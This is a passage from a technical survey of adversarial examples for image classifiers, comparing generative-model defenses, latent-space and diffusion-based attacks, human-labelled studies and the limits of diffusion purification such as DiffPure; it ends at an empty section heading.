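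An attack that searches latent codes is probably more likely to change the digit itself than one that adds pixel noise. Moving along a manifold of digits is the natural way to turn one digit into another, and the noise-based attack is designed to go well past the classifier's boundary. Jalal and colleagues report no human labels for their images, so some of the 97% of attacks that succeeded may have produced a different digit. The 3% figure is good evidence that the noise overcame the imperfect search, but it overstates the defense's error rate if labels changed. This is less of a concern for the attack on the ideal Defense-GAN, because its mean distance was only 2.1.

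### PixelDefend

PixelDefend also failed, but its failure is weaker evidence about on-manifold adversarial examples. Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network behind the defense at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce that accuracy to 9% at the same budget. They ran the defense with PixelCNN++, a later version of the PixelCNN, because a trained copy was available.

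The attack had to run the real purifier at every step. When Athalye and colleagues left it out and attacked only the classifier, the resulting images had no effect on the defended system. Purification removed perturbations designed for the classifier alone, as the off-manifold hypothesis would predict, but failed against perturbations designed for the purifier and classifier together.

A successful attack means that the classifier mislabeled the purified image. Athalye and colleagues did not search for misclassified images with high probability under the PixelCNN, or report how probable the purified images were. PixelDefend's greedy procedure might have stopped at an improbable image when a more probable one was available, or the purified image might have been highly probable and still have been misclassified. Only the second case would be the equivalent of an on-manifold adversarial example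 for this defense, which has no sharp learned manifold.

PixelDefend also did not make an adversarially trained network more robust against the attack tested. A defender able to use adversarial training would therefore have had no reason to add this purifier against that attack.

### Training on pairs of generated images

A classifier that errs on generated images can be trained on them, as Jalal and colleagues do in the Robust Manifold Defense. An inner search looks for pairs of latent codes whose images are close together but get different outputs, and training then changes the classifier to make the outputs agree. The method also trains the classifier on ordinary labeled images so that it doesn't learn to give the same answer for every image.

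The distance limit for these pairs is 2η + 2ε, slightly more than in the attack on INC. Here η is the distance of real images from the learned manifold, so a real image x has a generated image within η of it. An altered image x′ is at most ε from x, so it is within η + ε of that same generated image. Adding these two distances to the ε between x and x′ gives the limit, η + ε + (η + ε).

Jalal and colleagues conclude that removing all bad pairs would also remove adversarial examples near real images, but this follows only if a projector ensures that the classifier never receives x′ itself. The triangle inequality guarantees a generated image near x′, but without a projector the classifier may label that image correctly and still mislabel x′, as with an ordinary off-manifold adversarial example. In their MNIST experiment, they combined the pair search with ordinary adversarial training, which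 covers perturbations off the manifold.

They began with a classifier already adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They made one small update on 50 generated pairs, then ran five epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this cycle about ten times. The generator was a VAE trained only on MNIST training digits. The comparison included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The table gives accuracy on the original test digits under a 40-step gradient attack.

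| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The results were nearly the same with 100 steps instead of 40. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs helped because ordinary adversarial training had overfitted. It could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but only about 90% on the test digits. The pairs supplied new images that the classifier got wrong.

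The gain at 1.5 is substantial, but the result at 2.5 is a reason for caution. Accuracy fell by only one point at this budget, which is well above the one used in training, while the other two classifiers lost about 14 and 22 points. Athalye and colleagues list a weak response to a much larger budget among the warning signs of gradient masking. A real improvement could produce the same pattern, and the near-identical results with 100 steps give no sign that the attack stopped too early. But both tests used the same kind of gradient attack, so neither could rule out misleading gradients.

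Jalal and colleagues found that too many training updates on generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to flaws in the generator's images, to the point of random guessing on real digits. The pairs also have no true labels, so if the two images belong to different classes, training teaches the classifier to ignore a meaningful difference. Tramèr and colleagues showed the danger of ignoring such differences with a different MNIST classifier, which had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On digits that the researchers had altered by hand within that budget, it agreed with human judges only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer when the digit had changed.

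After retraining, the face classifier gave different labels to 22% of the pairs from the pair search, down from 57%, and its accuracy on clean faces behind INC rose from 84% to 90%. These results are evidence that retraining reduced the errors on the learned manifold but did not eliminate them.

### Images placed exactly on the manifold

Real images are never exactly on the learned manifold, which confounds most tests of on-manifold training. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) removed this mismatch by replacing the real images with generated ones. They took photographs from ten broad categories of ImageNet and trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 of them, keeping another 7,200 for testing. A StyleGAN is a GAN that converts its random code into a "style code" w, from which a second network g generates the image. For each photograph, they searched for the style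 code whose image was most similar, using both a learned measure of visual similarity and pixel differences. The resulting image g(w) replaced the photograph and kept its label.

Every image in the new dataset, OM-ImageNet, therefore lies on the learned manifold and has a known latent code. This makes the dataset a useful counterpart to FONTS, the dataset of letters drawn by a known program, but its images have varied textures, lighting and poses. It offers less certainty than FONTS because the set of all g(w) may include unrealistic pictures. An attack that stays within that set may still produce an image that doesn't look natural.

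Lin and colleagues trained several copies of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The pixel attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the latent attack could change each entry of the style code by up to 0.02. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, trains on both attacks and adds their losses. All accuracies in the table are on OM-ImageNet test images, and both attacks took 50 steps.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
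|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attack | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attack | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both attacks | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against either latent or pixel attacks gave little protection from the other. Latent training left the classifier almost unprotected against pixel changes, so robustness on the manifold did not spread to the space around it as hoped. Stutz and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with simpler images. Dual training, which uses both attacks, kept most of the protection against each, although training only on latent attacks protected better against those.

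Lin and colleagues used no projector, but the column for the latent attack also implies that, behind an exact projector, the ordinary classifier would get at most 0.26% of images right under this attack, and the classifier with latent training at most 27.53%. The first figure is close to the worst case that the fixed-point argument allows. But they do not give the pixel distance that corresponds to 0.02 in the style code, and they did not have human judges check that the attacked images kept their labels. A single generator covered all ten categories, so some attacked images may have changed category or may no longer clearly belong to any.

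Latent training also improved accuracy without an attack, from 74.72% to 78.10%, and to 80.77% when the training attack took a single step. On the real photographs, the ordinary classifier got 67.21% right, the one with single-step latent training 79.15%, and the one with dual training 74.72%. The benefit therefore extended to images the generator could not reproduce exactly. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, had seen most of the benefit disappear on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA.

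Dual training also helped against some attacks that neither part of the training had included. Accuracy on OM-ImageNet under an attack that adds artificial fog was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% for pixel training alone. Under an ℓ2 attack it was 51.36%, compared with 41.98%. On real photographs, however, dual training was slightly worse under the pixel attack, at 34.63% compared with 37.32%.

### Later work

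Researchers still use generative models for both attack and defense. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites Defense-GAN and the Robust Manifold Defense. It concerns attackers who see only the classifier's final decision, which gives them much less information than the white-box attackers who broke Defense-GAN had.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images in adversarial training. These representations tend to be most useful when the image contains a little noise. The adversarial examples come from ordinary ℓ∞ attacks on the pixels, whereas both Jalal and colleagues and Lin and colleagues searched latent codes for the classifier's errors for their training.

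## Generated adversarial images checked by human judges

Neither Jalal and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues reported human labels for their altered images. Such labels are rarely needed when the perturbation budget is small, because a 7 that has barely changed is still a 7. But an attacker may not need to start from a real image. To fool a system that reads traffic signs, for example, someone could make a new stop sign in an unusual font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels although people agree on its label, whether or not it is close to any given image. Without a perturbation budget, the only way to establish the true label is to ask people.

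Zhao, Dua and Singh took a step in this direction in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2018). They mapped a given image to a GAN's latent code and searched nearby codes for an image that fooled the classifier. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the given image and built the whole picture from scratch. (Yang Song, the first author, also led the work on PixelDefend.)

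### Searching a class-conditional generator

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) because, unlike an ordinary GAN, it let them choose which digit to generate. Its generator g(z, y) takes a class label y along with the latent code z. An auxiliary classifier c is trained to label both real and generated images, and the generator is penalized when c doesn't assign its image to the requested class. They trained the AC-GAN on all available images, including the test set, assuming that attackers can collect plenty of data. The classifiers under attack were trained only on the training images.

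Suppose the attacker wants an image that people read as a 3 and the classifier reads as an 8. The attack draws a random code z⁰ and then adjusts z, starting from z⁰, to minimize a loss with three terms,

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

- L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3)) is small when the target classifier f is confident that the generated 3 is an 8.
- L₁ is the average over all entries of the code of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0). It is zero while every entry stays within a small distance r of its starting value.
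- L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3)) is small when the auxiliary classifier still sees a 3.

The second term adds variety, since searches from different starting codes might otherwise all end at the same image. It also keeps the search near a code that the generator could have drawn at random. The third term is meant to preserve the class, on the hypothesis that c and f make largely unrelated mistakes. But its weight is zero in the published settings for every MNIST attack, so the class of those digits depended entirely on the label given to the generator and on staying near z⁰.

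A second version of the attack also adds noise to the generated image, producing g(z, y) + a · tanh(τ), where τ has one entry per pixel that the search can adjust. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than a, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets. The noise generally takes the image off the learned manifold, so only the version without noise is directly relevant to exact projection.

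### What the judges decided

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label images. Five workers judged each image and chose either a class or "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or fit no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. In a trial on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the official labels. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images.

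The first targets were two digit classifiers with certified robustness, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, the attack produced 1,000 noise-free images per digit, meant to cause any misclassification. The judges confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images that fooled the first classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the second. For 8s, the figure was above 96% with both classifiers, but for 1s it was only 48% and 57%. A 1 is little more than a stroke, and the search often seems to have turned it into something else.

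The attack on adversarially trained classifiers targeted a specific wrong class and produced 100 images for every pair of classes. The pixel attacks in the table are only a rough comparison, because they had a small budget and could target any wrong class.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of a pixel attack | Generated images confirmed by judges | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
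| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (male or female) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

An 85% success rate means that people confirmed the intended class in 85% of the images they judged. The search kept drawing new starting codes until it had an image that fooled the classifier, so every image that reached the judges was already a failure of either the classifier or the generator. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier gets generated digits wrong or how many searches failed along the way.

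The judges did not confirm the intended class in the other 15% or so. Song and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect the classifier, not the generator, to be at fault in most conflicts. They proved that for random linear maps with independent, bounded entries, an upper bound on the average change in each output grows with the number of inputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so the generator should be steadier. The judges' votes are much better evidence than this theorem, because trained networks aren't random linear maps, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and a small average change per pixel can still close the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

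### Why the certificates still hold

Kolter and Wong's classifier was certified on 94.2% of digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so no perturbation within that budget can fool it on more than 5.8% of them. Song and colleagues still found thousands of digits that it mislabels. The two results are compatible because each certificate covers only images close to one particular digit. The certificate for a given 7 guarantees that the classifier labels an image "7" if no pixel differs from that 7 by more than 0.1. Two people's handwritten 7s usually differ by far more than that at some pixel, so the certified regions around the digits in a dataset contain almost none of the ways to write a 7.

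The certificates imply that every generated image that fools the classifier is more than 0.1 away from every certified digit of its own class. If such a 7 were within 0.1 of a certified 7, the certificate would be false. The 2ε guarantee for exact projection offers no protection here because it covers only inputs within ε of a clean image.

A pixel attack with a large enough budget can also match these success rates, but the resulting images look altered. Song and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ budget to 0.31 for one certified classifier and 0.2 for the other, and the pixel attack succeeded on 86.0% and 83.5% of digits, respectively. They then showed people pairs of images, one adversarial and one from the dataset, and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the pixel-attacked digits in 92.9% and 87.6% of pairs, and the generated ones in 76.8% and 78.2%. The generated digits were harder to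 spot, but people still identified them more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The test did not include ordinary AC-GAN digits, so it is unclear whether people noticed flaws from the generator or flaws introduced by the search.

Song and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the confirmed MNIST images, which were made to fool one adversarially trained network. The same network design without adversarial training labeled 95.1% of the noise-free images correctly, an ordinary ResNet 92.7%, and the two certified classifiers 77.1% and 84.3%. Most of the errors were therefore specific to the attacked classifier, which suggests that the images were recognizable digits and not shapes that would confuse any network. With added noise, more of the errors carried over, and accuracy fell to 78.3% for the network without adversarial training and to 63.0% for Kolter and Wong's classifier.

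### From GANs to diffusion models

This method was mostly limited to digits and small faces, because a GAN's images of more varied scenes were less convincing and tended to deteriorate when an attack changed the latent code. Diffusion models produce far better images, and they do so over many steps, each of which an attack can alter. AdvDiffuser (2023) changed the partly denoised image to increase the classifier's loss. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023) found a latent code for a photograph and adjusted it, which could change the content of the scene as well as its texture. AdvDiff (2024) needed no photograph and added a push toward a wrong class while the model generated an image of the right one.

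AdvDiff guides its samples with the gradient of the classifier under attack, which can undermine the purpose of using a generator. According to Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, an image made with such guidance is often nearly identical to the one the model would have made without it, differing only by a small perturbation of the ordinary kind. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the sample toward realistic images while the gradient pulls it toward the nearest region the classifier mislabels, which is usually just off the manifold. If so, the attack uses a compute-intensive generator to produce the type of adversarial example that projection removes.

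### How NatADiff steers an image toward an error

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to avoid those small perturbations and produce visible changes in content. They noted that photographs that fool classifiers often contain features associated with the wrong class. A classifier that relies on the sea to recognize sharks, for instance, may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers the image toward a mixture of the two classes. In one of their examples, the true class is "burger" and the wrong class is "banana":

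1. Start from random noise and denoise it in 200 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model.
2. At each step, compare the model's prediction for the prompt "burger" with its prediction for no prompt. The difference gives a direction toward burgers. Do the same for the prompt "banana and burger", and combine the two directions.
3. After the early steps, estimate what the finished image will look like, apply several transformations to the estimate, and average the classifier's outputs. Push the image in the direction that raises the score for "banana".
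4. During part of the process, add some noise back and denoise again, five times over, so that the model can repair damage done by the pushes.
5. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, try again with a stronger push, up to five attempts in all.

Leaving out factors that depend on the noise level, the combined push at each step is

ω(1 − μ) · v(burger) + ρμ · v(banana and burger) + s · g,

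where v(·) is the direction for a prompt, g is the classifier's direction and s is its strength. Collins and colleagues set ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, so the weights on the two prompts are 6 and 1.5. The transformations in the third step matter because small adversarial perturbations tend to stop working when an image is rotated, cropped or shifted. Averaging over transformed copies cancels much of that signal and leaves a push toward features that survive, such as a banana's color or shape.

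Each experiment used 2,000 generated images and classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet classes. The wrong class was either chosen at random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class. The table shows how often the images from each attack on ResNet-50 caused errors in that classifier and in others the attack had not used. The vision transformer is a larger, more modern network.

| Images | ResNet-50 (attacked) | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ResNet | Vision transformer |
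|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 99.4% | 11.8% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 42.5% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 36.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% |

Steering may not explain all of the contrast with the pixel attack. In a smaller test with 50 images, Collins and colleagues weakened the steering until the images fooled ResNet-50 only 38% of the time. The eight other classifiers still mislabeled between 26% and 38% of them. These high and similar error rates suggest that ImageNet classifiers mislabel many Stable Diffusion images even with little steering, perhaps because the images differ from ImageNet photographs or don't quite show the class in the prompt. The error rate on images generated without steering would therefore be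 a fairer baseline than the error rate on unaltered photographs, which is too low.

### Human agreement and automatic scores

To check the labels, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff images each and asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. People reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Collins and colleagues note that AdvDiff's developers found a similar rate of changed labels, 10%, on MNIST.

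The figure is encouraging but covers fewer classes than the attack results do. The study used only 148 easily recognized classes of the 1,000, because untrained people can't reliably tell similar dog breeds apart. Yet choosing the wrong class by similarity often pairs two breeds, whose labels are the hardest to confirm. The participants also chose among three answers, whereas the judges of the generated digits had ten classes and "N/A". An image that contains both a burger and a banana could count as "burger" in this study, although "banana" would also be a defensible label.

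When Collins and colleagues raised μ, some pictures showed both objects and others showed only the wrong one, so the classifier's answer was correct. They chose μ = 0.2 after inspecting images by eye, although the attack's measured results favored a higher value. Between μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the average success rate over nine classifiers rose from 56.8% to 69.5%, and the automatic scores for image quality also improved. Those scores don't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so a clear picture of the wrong object can still score well.

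One of those scores, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a standard network. A lower score means the sets are more alike. With ImageNet's validation photographs as the reference, NatADiff scored 66.5 for random classes and 51.4 for similar ones. A set of real ImageNet photographs scored 58.0, worse than the images generated for similar classes. The score also depends heavily on the number of images. With the same settings for random classes, 50 NatADiff images scored 242.4, while 2,000 scored 66.5. FID is somewhat useful for comparing attacks on equal terms, but it can't show that a given image is realistic.

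*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks that alter an existing photograph leave it looking unmodified, which is a separate requirement from keeping its label. An attack succeeds if people give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks differs from that of real images by no more than a set tolerance. The study excluded photographs that the classifier already got wrong and photographs with more than one valid label, since either would let an attacker claim success without achieving anything. It screened participants for color blindness and collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people. Three of the attacks changed colors and three used diffusion models, and none of the six passed. The study left out images made from scratch because they have no original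 to compare with.

### The newest attacks

Both NatADiff and AdvDiff need the gradients of some classifier. Two attacks from 2026 need only the target classifier's scores. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, convert a photograph to noise with a diffusion model, then denoise it while making small trial changes and keeping the direction that raises a wrong class's score. With 720 queries per image, this reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. The strongest attack that transferred from other classifiers reduced it to 17.7%, with a worse FID.

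One variant also steers the diffusion model toward whichever class the classifier currently ranks second. It fools classifiers more often, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that strong guidance can introduce features of that class. NatADiff has the same problem at high values of μ. The alternative from Chen, Cheng and colleagues slightly changes the numerical encoding of the original prompt, which requires more queries but preserves image quality better. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, cites several other diffusion attacks of this kind, including SemDiff and ScoreAdv.

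*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches over written instructions instead of latent codes. A language model that can read images proposes edits to a photograph's background, weather or surface colors, and an image editor applies them. The attack combines the edits that bring the classifier closest to an error, using at most 100 queries per photograph. On every classifier tested, it succeeded more often than four earlier query-based attacks. Some successful instructions also worked on other photographs of the same class.

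Here the language model also replaces the human judges. It compares the edited picture with the original and rejects it if the main subject has changed or the edit looks implausible. This makes it practical to check pictures during the search, but it substitutes another model's output for a human label. An attack that keeps searching until a picture passes will tend to find the checker's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

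### Does a generated image lie on the data manifold?

Researchers disagree about whether these images fall within the distribution of natural data. Collins and colleagues aim for images close to natural test errors. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, call unrestricted adversarial examples "out-of-distribution samples", although Dai also helped develop AdvDiff. Song and colleagues likewise attribute their attack's success to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier trained on and those it later receives. If they are right, the generated digits are at least distributed differently from real ones.

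The fact that a generator made an image is weak evidence that the image lies on the data manifold. The generator's distribution may differ from the data's, for example because a continuous generator can produce images that bridge two classes. The digits that people could pick out in more than three quarters of pairs suggest such a mismatch. The maps that Collins and colleagues drew of ResNet-50's internal features may be another sign, since NatADiff images form separate clusters there between the real images of the two classes. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the images combine the two classes, but it could equally mean that few real photographs resemble them. The features also come from the network under attack, which would probably place an image between two classes if it confused the two.

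Guidance in a diffusion model can also take an image away from what the generator would normally produce, because the classifier's gradient alters the sample at every step and can move it to a region where the model assigns very low probability. This can't happen in the noise-free GAN attack, where the final image is always some g(z, y) and the code z stays near a random one. NatADiff's images for random wrong classes contained visible artifacts when the target was the vision transformer, and Collins and colleagues say that these artifacts inflated the measured success rate. With AdvDiff's guidance, the departure may be too small to see.

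Human votes on the label establish that the classifier made a real mistake, which latent searches without human judges leave uncertain. This is the main contribution of these studies to the question of on-manifold adversarial examples. But agreement on the label doesn't show that an image is on the manifold. People also read a 7 with faint adversarial noise as a 7, and such an image is the standard example of one that has left the manifold. They also recognize a cartoon dog as a dog, though it is far from the set of dog photographs. Testing whether an image looks real comes closer, but an image with an imperceptible perturbation would pass that test too.

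The relevant set for a defense is the defender's learned manifold. A digit from Song and colleagues' AC-GAN lies exactly on that AC-GAN's learned manifold, but Defense-GAN has its own generator, so its projection might still turn the digit into one that the classifier gets right. This limits what can be concluded about projection from the published success rates. Having a different generator offers little lasting protection, though, because a white-box attacker can search the defender's generator, as Athalye and colleagues and Jalal and colleagues did. Images can also be tested directly by passing them through the actual defense. When Collins and colleagues did this with a diffusion purifier, many NatADiff images still caused errors.

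### Photographs that need no generator

Real photographs avoid most of these doubts. For the ImageNet-A dataset, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues selected 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabeled, showing objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They did not alter the images or search a latent space for them. The ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, a snail as a cockroach, and a power switch as a pay phone. Collins and colleagues found that the gradient toward "snowplow" is concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks, which suggests that the network has learned to associate vehicles next to snow with plows.

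These images are natural photographs, so they are on the data manifold, and exact projection onto it would not correct any of the errors. But a defender's generator may be unable to produce such unusual pictures. Projection would then change them, which could help or hurt classification.

ImageNet-A is much easier for newer classifiers. It was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, but CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classified about 77% of them correctly in 2021, and CoCa, a larger model of a similar kind, classified about 90% correctly in 2022. Better training evidently removes many errors on real photographs, as Stutz and colleagues would predict. Newer classifiers still make mistakes on other photographs, so the fixed collection is now more useful as a record of one network's errors than as a test of current networks.

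Measured by FID, NatADiff's images for random wrong classes were closer to ImageNet-A's photographs, which are naturally occurring errors, than images made with AdvDiff's guidance (77.3 compared with 92.4). NatADiff's images for similar classes fooled other classifiers most often, but they were slightly farther from the photographs than AdvDiff's (95.9 compared with 92.7).

An attacker who may submit any photograph can use such errors directly, without a generator. This usually doesn't work if the attacker must stay within a small distance of a particular clean image, because the nearest mislabeled photograph in a collection like ImageNet-A shows a different scene.

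## Diffusion purifiers, which add noise instead of projecting

Most purifiers in use today add random noise to the input and then remove noise with a diffusion model, rather than projecting. Even a perfectly realistic photo comes out changed, so the proof that exact projection leaves on-manifold adversarial examples in place doesn't apply to them. A misclassified photo of a school bus beside a snowbank might come out with a slightly different bus that the classifier gets right. How often that happens depends on how far the purifier moves an image and how much of the nearby manifold the classifier gets wrong.

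### How DiffPure works

The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues. It takes an input x′, attacked or not, and a noise level t* between 0 and 1:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise, giving x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n. Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* rises.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
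3. Classify the resulting image.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) examines a typical setting for CIFAR-10 in which α is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3, roughly five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical, falls steadily as t* rises. Denoising can't reverse this, because applying the same random procedure to two distributions never increases their KL divergence. With an exact diffusion model and enough noise, purified attacked images therefore have almost the same distribution as real images.

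However, a realistic output can still have the wrong label. If t* is so high that nothing of the input remains, the purifier returns a random real image. The outputs then match the data distribution perfectly, but a picture of a cat may be replaced by one of a truck. The theorem makes no assumption about the attack, so it also covers on-manifold adversarial examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels the purified images correctly.

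A second theorem concerns the cost of the noise. If x is the clean image, δ the attacker's perturbation and x̂ the purified image, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C · √(1/α − 1) + S · γ.

Here C is a constant of at least √(2d) for d pixel values, S reflects the size of the learned score, and γ starts at zero and rises with t*. More noise increases the last two terms, so Nie and colleagues conclude that t* should be high enough to mask the perturbation but low enough to preserve the image's content. Because adversarial perturbations are small, the best t* is usually low.

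The bound is too loose to use for choosing t*. For CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the middle term alone is at least 26, while an all-black and an all-white image are only 111 apart on the same scale. The bound is also never below ‖δ‖, so it can't guarantee that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

### Random neighbors instead of a fixed point

If the diffusion model has learned the data distribution exactly, DiffPure's output is a random draw from the real images that could have produced the noisy image x(t*), weighted by how common each image is and how likely it is to produce x(t*) when noise is added. The purifier therefore replaces even an input already on the data manifold with a realistic image nearby, and adding more noise makes more distant images possible.

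The classifier sees only the neighbor, so an attack on a single run of the purifier succeeds as often as the classifier mislabels neighbors of the attacked image. Suppose it mislabels 5% of the neighbors of one image and 80% of the neighbors of another. If the defender takes a majority vote over 11 runs, the vote is wrong about six times in a million for the first image and 99% of the time for the second. An attack therefore succeeds reliably only if the classifier mislabels most of the image's neighbors.

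The circle example from the projection argument shows which errors these are. The true boundary between the classes is at an angle of 0.5, and the attacker has moved a clean image from 0 to 0.18. Suppose the purifier draws an angle from a normal distribution centered on 0.18, with a standard deviation that depends on the noise. The table compares three invented classifiers that all mislabel the point at 0.18. The first two are correct everywhere outside the stated region.

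| Where the classifier is wrong | Neighbors assigned to the other class, little noise (standard deviation 0.035) | The same, much noise (standard deviation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pocket, 0.178 to 0.182 | 5% | 15% |
| Wider patch, 0.13 to 0.23 | 85% | 28% |
| Misplaced boundary, 0.15 to 0.5 | 80% | 54% |

A little noise removes most of the effect of the narrow pocket, and more noise does the same for the wider patch. But more noise makes the result for the pocket worse, because 14% of the neighbors are now beyond 0.5 and truly belong to the other class. The error from the misplaced boundary remains at both noise levels. If the neighbors are spread evenly around a point past the boundary, more than half of them are past it too, so more noise only lowers that share toward 50%. More noise also harms clean inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the classifier with the misplaced boundary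 would mislabel 26% of the neighbors of the unattacked image at 0.

Adding noise doesn't reduce the classifier's average error rate on real data. If clean inputs follow the data distribution and the diffusion model is exact, the purified images follow that distribution too, so the classifier is wrong on the same share of them, judged by the purified images' own true labels. The purifier moves some images out of error regions and an equal share into them. The noise helps only under attack, because the attacker can no longer choose exactly which image the classifier sees.

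Measurements by Liu and Wei suggest that a real classifier's errors resemble the misplaced boundary more than the pocket. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they found an adversarial perturbation and then gradually rotated random perturbations of the same length toward it. Accuracy typically stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, as it would if all the errors lay beyond a nearly flat boundary. They conclude that the error regions are large and continuous, so small random noise seldom leads out of them. But they searched all pixel directions, most of which lead off the manifold, where denoising can remove the perturbation itself. The error regions on the manifold could have a different shape.

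### Where purified images end up

Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as recovering clean images from attacked ones. Liu and Wei tested this by measuring the distance to the clean image before and after purification. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to a pixel rose from 0.03 to 0.32. A score of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Distances also rose on ImageNet, with several other attacks and samplers, and with random noise in place of an attack.

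Purification thus moves an image farther from the clean original but may still bring it closer to the manifold. A nearby realistic image can easily be farther from the original than an attacked copy with barely visible noise. Liu and Wei also found that purification lowered the Fréchet inception distance between attacked and clean images, which is consistent with the images becoming more realistic as a group. But a lower distance didn't reliably go with higher robustness across the purifiers and noise levels they compared.

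The replacement also depends far more on the purifier's noise than on the attacker's perturbation. When Liu and Wei purified slightly perturbed copies of an image with fresh noise for each, the copies' typical distance from their center rose from 1.00 to 3.28. When they used the same noise for every copy, the copies moved in nearly the same direction and the distance fell to 0.24. They estimate that the purifier's noise accounted for about 170 times as much variation in the output as the perturbations did.

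The perturbation shrinks faster in some directions than in others. Liu and Wei first explain this with Gaussian data, where small steps follow the score toward higher probability. Each step of size h multiplies the perturbation in a given direction by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. The data vary more along the manifold than off it, so a perturbation along the manifold shrinks more slowly. For example, with h = 0.01 and an invented variance of 1 along the manifold, the factor is 0.99 and 90% of the perturbation remains after ten steps. With an invented variance of 0.02 off the manifold, the factor is 0.5 and only 0.1% remains.

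They derive a similar contrast for diffusion models, assuming the score changes slowly along the manifold and quickly off it. As a check, they tracked random perturbations through the denoising steps. The perturbations shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected if the parts off the manifold disappeared and the parts along it remained. They did not run an attack confined to the manifold, so the evidence that such attacks would survive is indirect.

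If the account is right, the attacker still controls where the cloud of neighbors is centered. As in the circle example, moving an image along the manifold moves the whole cloud almost as far. The noise then determines which neighbor the classifier receives. A diffusion purifier therefore shares the main limitation of projection, but the attacker must find a larger region of errors.

### How much the randomness contributes

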